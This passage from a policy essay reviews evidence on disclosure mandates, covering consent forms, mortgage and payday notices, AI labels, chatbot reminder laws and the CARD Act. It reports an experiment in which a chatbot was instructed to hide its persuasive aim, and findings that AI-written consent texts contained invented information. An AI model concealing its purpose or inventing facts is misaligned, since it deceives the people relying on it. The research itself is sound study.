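Records of real shoppers avoid this problem and show even less reading. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read little of it. The share of NameDrop participants who opened the privacy policy was more than a hundred times higher. The comparison is rough because NameDrop's sign-up page asked people directly whether they wanted to read the policy.

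Bakos and his co-authors tested an economic argument that a few careful readers protect everyone else, because sellers need to keep those readers' business. With only one or two readers per 1,000 shoppers, a seller loses little by ignoring them. Their data do not rule out other ways of protecting shoppers, who may learn about bad terms from reviews or the news, and a journalist who reads one license can warn many people. License agreements are also an extreme case, because they mostly concern disputes that a buyer never expects to have. A rejection letter is about the person who opens it, so the accountant would probably read hers.

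Making a document easier to find does little to get people to read it. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed 47,399 households to 81 software retailers and estimated that more prominent license agreements were only about 0.36 percent more likely to be viewed. People pay more attention to a short text placed directly in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment in which almost 80 percent of 64 participants who received only a link to a privacy policy agreed without clicking on it. Another group was shown the 451-word policy itself and spent close to a minute on it. Reading it all would normally take a little under two minutes, so many of them probably read a good part of it. But they had only one policy to read, and a home buyer with 49 documents to sign would need most of an hour to give each one a minute.

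### Whether people understand

Doctors who run clinical trials must explain the study to patients and obtain their consent, and researchers have often tested what the patients understood. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 such studies. About 76 percent of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time. Only 52 percent understood randomization, which means that chance decides who gets which treatment, and 55 percent could name at least one risk. The proportion who understood had not risen in 30 years. (The journal PLOS ONE published an updated meta-analysis in 2024 but withdrew it in a *Retraction* (2025).)

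The studies behind these averages differ widely. Some researchers questioned patients immediately after they consented and others waited years, so some of the apparent misunderstanding is forgetting. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) is a review of 14 studies in which the share of patients who understood randomization ranged from 10 to 96 percent.

The lowest figure came from a study of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina. About 51 percent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 percent scored high on the test. This overconfidence weakens a notice further, because patients who think they understand have little reason to ask questions.

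Mortgage borrowers do somewhat better, at least with the forms in front of them. US law has required lenders to disclose mortgage costs since 1968. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested the forms for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They recruited 819 people in 12 places who had recently taken out a mortgage, gave each person forms for two hypothetical fixed-rate loans, and asked about the costs. Half of the participants received the forms that lenders were using at the time.

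Those participants answered 61 percent of the questions correctly. Thirty-seven percent could not tell which of the two loans was cheaper, and about half could not identify the loan amount. Two thirds did not realize they would pay a penalty for refinancing with another lender within two years. Nearly nine in ten could not find the total up-front charges. Actual borrowers probably understood less, because the test forms included useful items that the law did not require, such as the interest rate.

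A lack of financial sophistication is unlikely to explain these results, because people with subprime loans, which lenders make to riskier borrowers, scored only 2.4 percentage points below the others. Lacko and Pappalardo also interviewed 36 recent borrowers and compared what they believed about their mortgages with the paperwork. Many had loans that cost significantly more than they thought. Some seemed to discover this during the interview, including people who had spent considerable time comparing offers.

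### What redesign changes

The other half of the FTC's participants used a new form. Lacko and Pappalardo had ignored the existing disclosures and designed it around what a borrower most needed to know. They put all the key costs on the first page in simple language, and the details on two more pages.

Three recent randomized trials and a larger, older one tested changes to medical consent. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues rewrote the 21-page form from a real stroke-prevention study as a 14-page version and a 3-page version, both in much simpler language and with tables and timelines. They then asked 334 adults to imagine they were patients deciding whether to join the study.

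Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, studied patients joining an international trial on when people with HIV should start treatment. They assigned 77 clinics to the standard form and 77 to one less than a third as long, and 4,229 patients completed a survey after consenting. Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, added videos of about 13 minutes to an online consent form for a real study of obesity and heart disease. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (2026), a study on people with limited English, 91 participants simulated consenting to cancer treatment, using a form in either English only or two languages.

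| Trial | What the test measured | Original form | Changed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacko and Pappalardo | Questions about hypothetical mortgages, form in hand | 61% correct | 80% correct |
| Emanuel and colleagues | Questions about a hypothetical drug trial, from memory | 65.7% correct | 79.3% correct (14 pages), 69.3% (3 pages) |
| Grady and colleagues | Real patients who understood randomization | 82% | 80.2% |
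| Gouda and colleagues | Real volunteers with at least 5 of 7 answers right | 87.3% | 83.9% to 87.2%, depending on the video |
| *Translation approaches* | Participants who understood that the treatment would not cure the disease | 34.8% | 60.0% |

The mortgage result is strong evidence against the view that disclosure forms are about as clear as they can be. With the new form, the share of people who could not find the total up-front charges fell from 87 to 22 percent. The gains were largest for complicated loans, where one would expect simplification to be hardest. But the result also gives some support to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that complicated decisions limit what a simple form can do. With the new form, 24 percent of participants still could not tell which loan was cheaper. Thirty percent missed a large balloon payment, a lump sum due at the end of the loan, even though the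 new form highlighted it. The same share missed it with the old forms.

Shortening a form is not enough to make it clearer. Emanuel and colleagues found no significant difference between the 3-page form and the 21-page original, while the 14-page version did best. The drug's most common risk was correctly named by 31 percent of people with the original form and 68 percent of those with the 14-page form, so about a third of the latter group still did not know it. More than 90 percent of every group said they felt well informed, even though readers of the original form got a third of the answers wrong on average.

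Emanuel and colleagues' participants also had unusually good conditions for reading. They knew the researchers would test them, and a timer on each page encouraged them not to rush. They had no illness to worry about and nobody to explain the form to them.

The HIV trial is the better guide to practice, and its shorter form made almost no difference. The margin of error rules out a gain of more than about five percentage points on the question about randomization. One likely reason is that staff talked to patients about the trial before they signed, often for an hour or more, and a good conversation can make up for a bad form. Another is that the shorter form was only about one school grade easier to read, while Emanuel and colleagues cut the reading level by almost five grades. (Ezekiel Emanuel worked on both trials.) We can't tell from the two trials how much each reason mattered. The shorter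 form didn't reduce patients' understanding either, so it could save them reading time.

Gouda and colleagues' videos could not have raised the pass rate much, since almost nine in ten people passed with text alone. The test also covered only people who agreed to join the study, so it missed anyone who gave up because the form confused them.

Methods that make the reader respond work better. In trials of consent to surgery and other medical procedures between 2008 and 2018, extra or simplified written material improved comprehension in 6 of 14 cases, and interactive digital tools did so in 11 of 13. Comprehension also improved in all three trials in which clinicians questioned patients and then went over what they had misunderstood. Many of these trials had weak designs and the last group is tiny, but the pattern is plausible, because a clinician who asks questions finds out which patients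 have not understood. A lender or employer could do the same, but the cost would rise with every customer or applicant, and a law requiring it would impose much more than a duty to provide a notice.

AI can now rewrite consent forms cheaply, but nobody has shown that patients understand more as a result. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American medical centers, lowering their reading level from about college to ninth grade. None of the studies of rewritten forms covered by the review showed better comprehension. AI-written forms can also contain false statements, and believing one leaves a patient worse off than being confused. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (2026), three rheumatologists compared consent texts for 70 patients without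 knowing who had written them. They rated the AI's texts well above the physicians' for quality, but 27 percent of the AI's texts contained invented information, compared with none of the physicians'.

### Whether information changes choices

Understanding a loan's terms protects a borrower only if it changes what she does. The best experiment on whether it does took place in the shops of a national chain of payday lenders. Payday loans are small, expensive and due on the borrower's next payday. Many borrowers cannot repay on time and pay a new fee to extend the loan. A fee of $45 every two weeks adds up to $270 over twelve weeks, though it sounds modest.

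In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) had payday loan shops print short messages on the envelopes that held borrowers' cash. One message added up the dollar fees over time and compared them with the cost of other ways to borrow. Another compared annual interest rates, and a third showed how long borrowers typically take to repay. A comparison group did not get this information.

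Bertrand and Morse report that the message with the dollar fees reduced the number of borrowers who took out further payday loans by 11 percent over the next four months. The amount borrowed fell by a larger percentage. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, reports that borrowing per pay cycle fell by $55 (23 percent) with the message about dollar fees, $38 (16 percent) with the one about interest rates and $28 (12 percent) with the one about repayment times.

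The first two figures differ even though an annual rate and a running total of fees describe the same cost. The total seems to have had a larger effect, probably because a borrower can compare it directly with her paycheck. This fits Bubb's point that a disclosure can influence people without teaching them much. The difference also shows that researchers can find better wording by testing several versions on real customers, which legislators rarely do before writing a notice into law.

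*Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, points out that the lender's behavior stayed the same throughout the experiment, which is a serious limit. If the law required such envelopes everywhere, lenders would have a reason to change their fees, play down the message at the counter, or hand over the cash in some other way. The experiment also does not show whether people who stopped taking payday loans were better off, since some may have borrowed elsewhere or missed a bill. Bertrand and Morse take no position on whether better disclosure is a sufficient remedy for payday borrowing. They stress that it costs little, which is a good argument for printing the envelopes whatever else the law does.

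Lenders' behavior matters for mortgages too. Lacko and Pappalardo said in a 2008 presentation, *Improving Mortgage Disclosures*, that the FTC's cases against deceptive lenders had shown that the disclosures then in use did not prevent deception. Participants in their experiment read the forms without a salesperson beside them. When the FTC published the study, its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, also said that disclosures alone would not prevent deceptive lending, according to *FTC Releases Mortgage Study* (2007), a notice from ALTA, a trade association for title insurers.

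These results can be used to estimate roughly how many of the 500 wrongly rejected applicants in the worked example a redesigned notice would protect. If it raised understanding from 40 percent to about 52 percent, the same proportional gain as the new mortgage form produced, it would protect 26 people instead of 20. If it worked as well as the payday envelopes and changed the outcome for 11 percent of those who received it, it would protect 55. The duty of care protected 100 when half of the employers obeyed it and 20 when a tenth did, so a very good notice could protect more people than a badly enforced duty. But if applicants opened the notice as rarely as shoppers open license agreements, only one of the 500 would see it, and better wording would not help the rest.

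The figure of 55 is also generous, because payday borrowers could protect themselves by not borrowing again, whereas a rejected job applicant needs the employer to reconsider. None of these experiments tested a notice whose reader depended on someone else to act.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A notice may change nothing, but it can also do damage if it affects the person who gives it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied this with jars of coins. Some participants estimated how much money a jar contained and earned more for accuracy. They saw the jar only briefly, so they relied on advisers who could examine it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was high, and only some of the people they advised were told about this conflict.

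Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the listener knew about it. Cain and colleagues give two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice has an incentive to inflate it, and one who has given fair warning may feel morally free to exaggerate. The listeners did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

Whether disclosure hurts the listener depends on which increases more, the adviser's exaggeration or the listener's discounting. In an invented example, suppose disclosure leads an adviser to add $4 to an already inflated figure, and the listener, now warned, takes off $2 more than before. The listener's estimate ends up $2 further from the truth than it would have been without disclosure. If the listener took off $6 more, disclosure would help.

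In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers ran further experiments on both motives and again found that disclosure can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Deck and Tracy also used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, but they tested whether advisers with reputations to protect would stay honest. They conclude that a disclosure mandate can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

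In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that in some other laboratory experiments, disclosure does less harm or even helps when advisers get feedback, face sanctions or follow professional norms. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor whose research a drug company funds may sincerely believe in the drug, and a patient cannot know how much to discount a sincere opinion. The reply is persuasive for medicine, though Cain is defending his own earlier finding. It is weaker when the adviser knows the product is bad, as a dishonest mortgage broker does.

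Disclosure therefore seems to risk backfiring in some settings but not in all. The backfire requires someone who can adjust the advice after disclosing, so it does not apply to a fixed text such as a consent form or a fee table. It could apply to a broker who earns a commission, or to a company whose chatbot recommends products that it is paid to promote. Clearer wording may not help, because an adviser who has given a very clear warning may feel even more entitled to exaggerate. Sanctions for misleading advice are more promising, since they give the adviser a reason to stay honest even when the listener does not discount the advice enough. But such sanctions regulate the advice itself, and in that respect they are closer to a duty of care than to a transparency mandate.

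## Experiments on AI labels, chatbot notices and explanations

Mortgage disclosures and consent forms describe what a person is about to agree to. The most common AI notices state only that AI wrote a text, made a picture or is answering the user's questions. Several laws now require such notices, and researchers have begun to test their effects.

### What the laws require

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are talking to AI. Developers can omit the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the exception is narrow, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate,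 so that software can recognize this content as AI-generated. Systems already on the market in August had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule.

Deployers must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health, unless someone has reviewed its substance or an editor controls it. A company that uses AI to read people's emotions must tell them, but need not say why. The act does not apply to people who post deepfakes in a private capacity. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

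In the United States, the main notice rules for chatbots are state laws on companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with such laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

Many of these laws require the chatbot to keep reminding users that it is not human. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one every three hours for minors only. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would never reach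 a three-hour reminder. FPF's *The Rest of the West*, a comparison of the three West Coast laws, points out that California's law leaves unclear whether a short break restarts the clock.

Besides requiring notices, all three West Coast laws require operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct the user to a crisis line. Washington's law also forbids chatbots from claiming to be human and restricts techniques that keep minors talking, such as discouraging breaks. Oregon's law prohibits giving minors output that would "simulate emotional dependence."

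Two states have since gone further. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 California enacted a law imposing a risk-management duty on chatbot developers, who must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit. It also describes a New York law, signed in October, that prohibits a dozen features in companion chatbots for under-18s from January 1, 2027. One of them is pretending to be human, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). Both states already had reminder laws, so their legislators evidently did not think reminders were enough for children. But they had little data on whether reminders worked, so the new laws are better evidence of political concern than of reminders failing.

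### Whether labels change what people believe

Four large experiments tested labels on text, pictures or a chatbot. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to read a message, written by the language model GPT-4o, in favor of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model and others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no information about the author. They measured participants' support for the policy before and after they read the message.

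For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat live with a bot in the week before Article 50 took effect. The bot argued for a policy and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group got no notice. A second saw the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The third saw the same label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

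The other two experiments used news content. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income in the style of a BBC web page. For half of them, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. The posts combined true and false claims with real and AI-made images in equal numbers. A control group saw no labels, while two other groups saw labels on AI-made images. In one of these two groups, a third of the posts were wrongly labeled or wrongly left unlabeled.

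| Study | Belief measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Change in support for a policy, on a 100-point scale | 9.7 points on average; the AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Change in support for a policy, on a 100-point scale | 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label, 6.3 with the label and the instructions |
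| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of the article, interest in the policy and support for it | Accuracy down by 4.1% of the scale and interest by 3.2%; no significant change in support |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Whether a false claim with an AI-made image is true | 82.1% judged correctly without a label, 84.9% with one |

Participants in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment noticed the label and believed it: 94.6 percent of those shown the AI label thought that AI had written the message, compared with 31 percent of those shown no label. But the label didn't change how far the message moved people's opinions. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about two points compared with no label.

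In the chatbot experiment, too, almost all participants knew they were talking to AI (98 to 99 percent in every group, including those who got no notice), so the notice gave them almost no new information. A company in the same position might argue that Article 50 did not require a notice because the use of AI was obvious. The result is therefore weak evidence about cases such as an AI voice on the telephone, which people could more easily mistake for a person.

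Showing people the bot's instructions gave them the new information that someone had set it up to change their minds, and halved its effect. This is the most encouraging result for disclosure in the group, but Article 50 does not require this kind of disclosure. The EU does require political advertisements to name their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that rule as a model. They add that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the deployer reports, so it would have to be binding and open to audit. The researchers quoted the bot's real instructions, but a campaign that wanted to mislead people could describe its bot as a neutral information service, and that notice might make the bot more persuasive.

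People who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Such disapproval could pressure campaigns to stop using hidden persuasion, though the experiment measured only opinions. It also could not show whether people would have avoided the bot altogether, because everyone had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with it.

A label that makes messages less persuasive does not always protect readers better. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages before showing them to anyone, so a label that made readers resist the messages would have made them resist accurate information. Their finding is strong evidence that a label does not weaken persuasion in general, but it does not show whether a label helps people reject lies.

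Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment addresses that question because it included both true and false claims. Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI-made images. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, participants who saw labels were a little worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have taken the label as a judgment about whether the claim was true, though it only described how the image was made.

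Labels would work better in a feed where almost every AI-made picture accompanied a lie, because the labelled posts that readers doubted would usually be false. They would work less well as honest publishers used more AI illustrations. Their bad effect on real photographs matters in either case, since anyone who wants to deceive can put a false caption on an old photograph.

Earlier experiments on AI labels had conflicting results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. The results may differ partly because researchers ask different questions. Readers can rate an argument as weaker because a machine wrote it and still change their opinion, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the label affected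 perceived accuracy but not support for the policy. They also found a smaller effect on perceived accuracy among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so the penalty for AI authorship may shrink as people get used to the technology.

All four experiments measured awareness, belief or intentions immediately after a single exposure. None measured what people later did or whether anyone came to harm, so even the halving of persuasion cannot yet be counted as a halving of harm when comparing transparency mandates with a duty of care.

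### Whether honesty about AI use costs trust

Many disclosures rely on people to admit that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how others respond. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), more than 5,000 people took part, and trust fell every time. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18 percent less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less.

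Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a law that made disclosure routine would not prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

The outcome here was trust, a belief rather than a behavior, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the penalty discourages honest disclosure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a designer loses 20 points of a client's trust by admitting AI use and 40 points if someone else exposes it. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50 percent. Fines make exposure worse for the designer and better detection makes it more likely, so a disclosure law could make honesty the better choice if authorities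 enforced it, but without enforcement it would mostly penalize the people who obey it.

According to the economic argument about unraveling, people will disclose because silence looks suspicious. In Gallegos and colleagues' unlabeled group, more participants thought a human had written the message than thought AI had, which suggests that this pressure is weak. People would often assume that designers who say nothing had not used AI. This might change as AI use becomes more common, and the trust penalty could also fade, but the University of Arizona, where both researchers work, describes that as unclear.

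The European Commission wants labels to help people "calibrate their trust," according to its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Well-calibrated people would trust careless AI use less and careful use about as much as before. Schilke and Reimann's participants lost trust even when they learned that a human had checked the work, which looks more like a general dislike of AI than calibration. Some of that distrust might still be justified, because human review can be superficial and a client cannot check it.

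### Tracing content and the right to know

The best case for labels is that they can be useful even if they change no one's mind. A platform's software can detect a machine-readable mark that users never see, then label the content, show it to fewer people or send it to a moderator. Many platforms have adopted a standard called C2PA, which attaches a signed record of the tool that made a file, its author and its editing history. Such a record on a fake video gives an investigator a lead, and a record from the camera makes a genuine photograph easier to defend. YouTube already uses these records to mark some videos as filmed with a camera.

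This is a form of disclosure to specialists, and it avoids most of the steps at which consumer notices fail. But marks are easy to remove, as *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, points out. A screenshot strips a C2PA record. People who want to deceive have the strongest reason to remove marks, so marks are probably most useful for the large volume of content that nobody has tried to disguise. *Drowning in AI Slop* concludes that platforms bear much of the responsibility for acting on AI-generated content. Marks help platforms meet that responsibility but don't give them a reason to do so.

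People may also have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine, whatever they do with the information. Someone might not want to discuss a bereavement with software, or might object to being fooled. On this view, a label succeeds if it makes people aware of the AI. A label on text clearly did, raising the share who knew that AI was the author from 31 to about 95 percent. Support for labels was also high in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, where about 76 percent of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms and 13.5 percent were against.

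A right to know is a good reason to require labels, even if every experiment were to find that they have no effect on persuasion. But this reason does not depend on labels preventing harm, so it does not justify using them in place of a duty of care that might prevent it.

Gaps in the law also weaken the right. Article 50 leaves out private individuals and most text that an editor has reviewed, and few users will know where these exceptions begin. In *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024) warn that rules with limited coverage can create a false sense of security, because people get used to labels and stop looking for AI where the law requires no label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result for real photographs suggests this worry is realistic, since unlabeled lies gained credibility when other posts carried labels.

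### Reminders from companion chatbots

In several studies, people in relationships with chatbots formed strong attachments even though they knew they were not talking to a human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo cite these studies in a February 2026 opinion paper to dispute the assumption behind reminder laws that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they keep hearing that it is not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper.

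Knowing that a chatbot is not human might even strengthen a user's attachment to it. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them, and confiding in someone tends to create closeness. A reminder could then draw their attention to the quality that attracts them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on why people see chatbots as human-like, finds that a better technical understanding of AI does not necessarily reduce this tendency.

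The more serious concern is that reminders could hurt lonely users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that a person who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel more alone when told that it isn't human, and that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Interviews make the first claim plausible. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, described feeling sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else." The participant already knew they were talking to a machine, so the remark shows that this knowledge can be painful, but not that periodic reminders add to the pain.

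The argument is a reason to test reminders, and Laestadius calls finding the best way to give them a critical research priority. She and Campos-Castillo do not reject all reminders. They think a reminder is likely to do less harm in a casual conversation than when someone is seeking comfort. Contrary to this advice, state laws time reminders by the clock, so people with the longest sessions receive the most. These people are also likely to include many of the most isolated users.

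*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, lasted 21 days and found that chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Unlike most of the label experiments, the trial measured something close to harm, but its evidence about reminders is indirect because it tested only the chatbot.

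If ordinary use does no harm on average, a reminder can prevent little harm for most people. The harm that worries legislators is likely to fall on a small number of heavy or vulnerable users, and a trial with 183 people is too small to provide much evidence about them. In that trial, people with a stronger desire for social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with other people. A trial of reminders would most need to include these users.

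Companies could run such a trial easily, since they control when each user sees a message. They could randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders, then compare how long users stay, how dependent they feel and how often they show signs of distress. California's reminder for minors also tells them to take a break, according to the statutory text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). Telling minors to take a break might work just by interrupting the session, much as the payday envelopes worked without teaching borrowers much. A trial could test that part of the reminder separately.

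Until there is such evidence, reminders are a poor substitute for rules about how companion chatbots behave. Washington's rule against discouraging breaks also has no track record, but it restrains the chatbot directly. A reminder works only if a lonely user decides to stop talking to her only companion.

### Explanations of automated decisions

Giardini and colleagues distinguish two aims of transparency laws: telling people that an AI system is in use and explaining how it works. Labels and reminders serve only the first. Someone who has lost a loan or a job needs an explanation, and EU law goes further in providing one than Colorado's notices after an adverse decision.

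The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU law, this information must help people decide whether to use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. The EU's highest court has ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an employer might not escape the rule just because a manager formally approves the software's ranking. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a narrower right to an explanation for some decisions outside the data protection rule. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the logic behind it.

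An explanation could help people notice a mistake, such as a missing qualification. It could also persuade them to accept a wrong decision by making it look careful. The experiments on labels cannot show which happens more often, because a label contains no reasons to examine. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' design suggests how to find out. Researchers would have to give people a mixture of correct and incorrect decisions and count the challenges to each separately.

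Suppose software rejects 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and a quarter of each group would appeal without an explanation. (These figures are invented too.)

| Explanation given | Appeals by the 20 wrongly rejected | Appeals by the 80 correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 |
| One that makes everyone suspicious | 10 | 40 |
| One that reveals errors | 10 | 8 |
| One that reassures everyone | 2 | 8 |

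The second row would rank highest in a study that only counted appeals, because it has 50, although the 18 appeals in the third row uncover just as many errors. The last row might rank highest in a study that asked people whether they were satisfied with the explanation, even though it leaves 18 wrongly rejected people without a review. Counting appeals measures behavior, and appeals prevent harm only if the reviewer then reverses the wrong decisions.

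The right level of detail depends on the reader. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that source code or a model's parameters would not help an average person, but a civil society organization or someone with technical skills might use a more detailed account. An organization could also compare explanations from many applicants, which might reveal a pattern like the age gap in the accountant's case.

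## Before-and-after studies of consumer disclosure laws

Studies of older consumer laws compare outcomes before and after a law took effect, so they can capture how companies responded to it, which experiments that only test a notice can't do. The most useful of these studies examines an American credit card law that combined a disclosure with limits on what banks could charge.

### Fee limits and a disclosure in one law

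Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act in May 2009. From February 2010, banks could charge a customer a fee for going over her credit limit only if she had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, penalty fees had to be "reasonable and proportional." For late fees, this generally meant no more than $25, or $35 if one of the customer's previous six payments was also late.

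The disclosure also began in February 2010. Monthly statements had to show how long it would take to pay off the balance by making only minimum payments, the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months, and the total cost of each option. Someone who owed $3,000 at the average interest rate would have seen a suggested payment of about $110. Lawmakers hoped people would pay off their debts faster and so pay less interest.

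Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, used records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks to measure the effects of the fee limits and the disclosure. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group covered by a law with the change in a similar group not covered. Comparing 2009 with 2011 alone would not have isolated the law's effects, because the economy was recovering from a financial crisis and borrowers' behavior was changing anyway.

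The CARD Act covered consumer cards but not small business cards, which are otherwise much alike. Most banks issue both through the same division and check the applicant's personal credit score for both, and many people use business cards for personal spending. Suppose, for illustration, that fees fell from 10 to 6 percent of balances on consumer cards and from 10 to 9 percent on business cards. The one-point fall on business cards is an estimate of how much consumer card fees would have fallen without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the other three points.

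This reasoning holds only if consumer and business cards would have followed the same trend without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, but fees, interest and balances on both moved together before the act. Over-limit fees on consumer cards dropped to almost nothing when the new rule took effect, while those on business cards continued on their earlier path.

Borrowers with credit scores below 660 gained most from the fee limits. Their fees had averaged 14.7 percent of their balances a year, and the act cut this by 5.3 percentage points, or about $58 per account. For borrowers with higher scores, the cut was 0.5 percentage points, or about $8. The average saving across all borrowing was 1.6 percent of balances, or $11.9 billion a year on the country's $744 billion of credit card debt.

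The disclosure raised the share of accounts paying roughly the suggested amount by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the additional customers paying that amount would otherwise have paid more or less, so they made the most favorable assumption, that all of them would have paid nothing. Customers who paid nothing owed $2,957 on average at 21.7 percent interest, and paying the suggested 3.7 percent of that balance would have saved them about $24 a year in interest. Because only 0.4 percent of accounts switched, the national saving was at most about $57 million a year.

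The fee limits saved $22.58 per account a year, about 200 times as much as the disclosure, which saved about ten cents.

Keys and Wang (2016), in *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards*, used different data and reached almost the same figure for the disclosure. They found that fewer than 1 percent of accounts adopted the suggested payment, which saved $62 million a year. Some people could afford to pay more but stay close to the minimum because that number is in front of them. Keys and Wang estimated that if all of these people had switched to the suggested payment, they would have saved over $2 billion a year. That is about a sixth of what the fee limits saved.

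### How much the ratio depends on the details

The fee limits were meant to reduce fees and the disclosure was meant to reduce interest, so the ratio does not compare two ways of solving the same problem. Nobody tested whether a clear warning about fees would have reduced them. But the disclosure addressed the larger cost, since interest averaged $168 a year per account and fees averaged $58.

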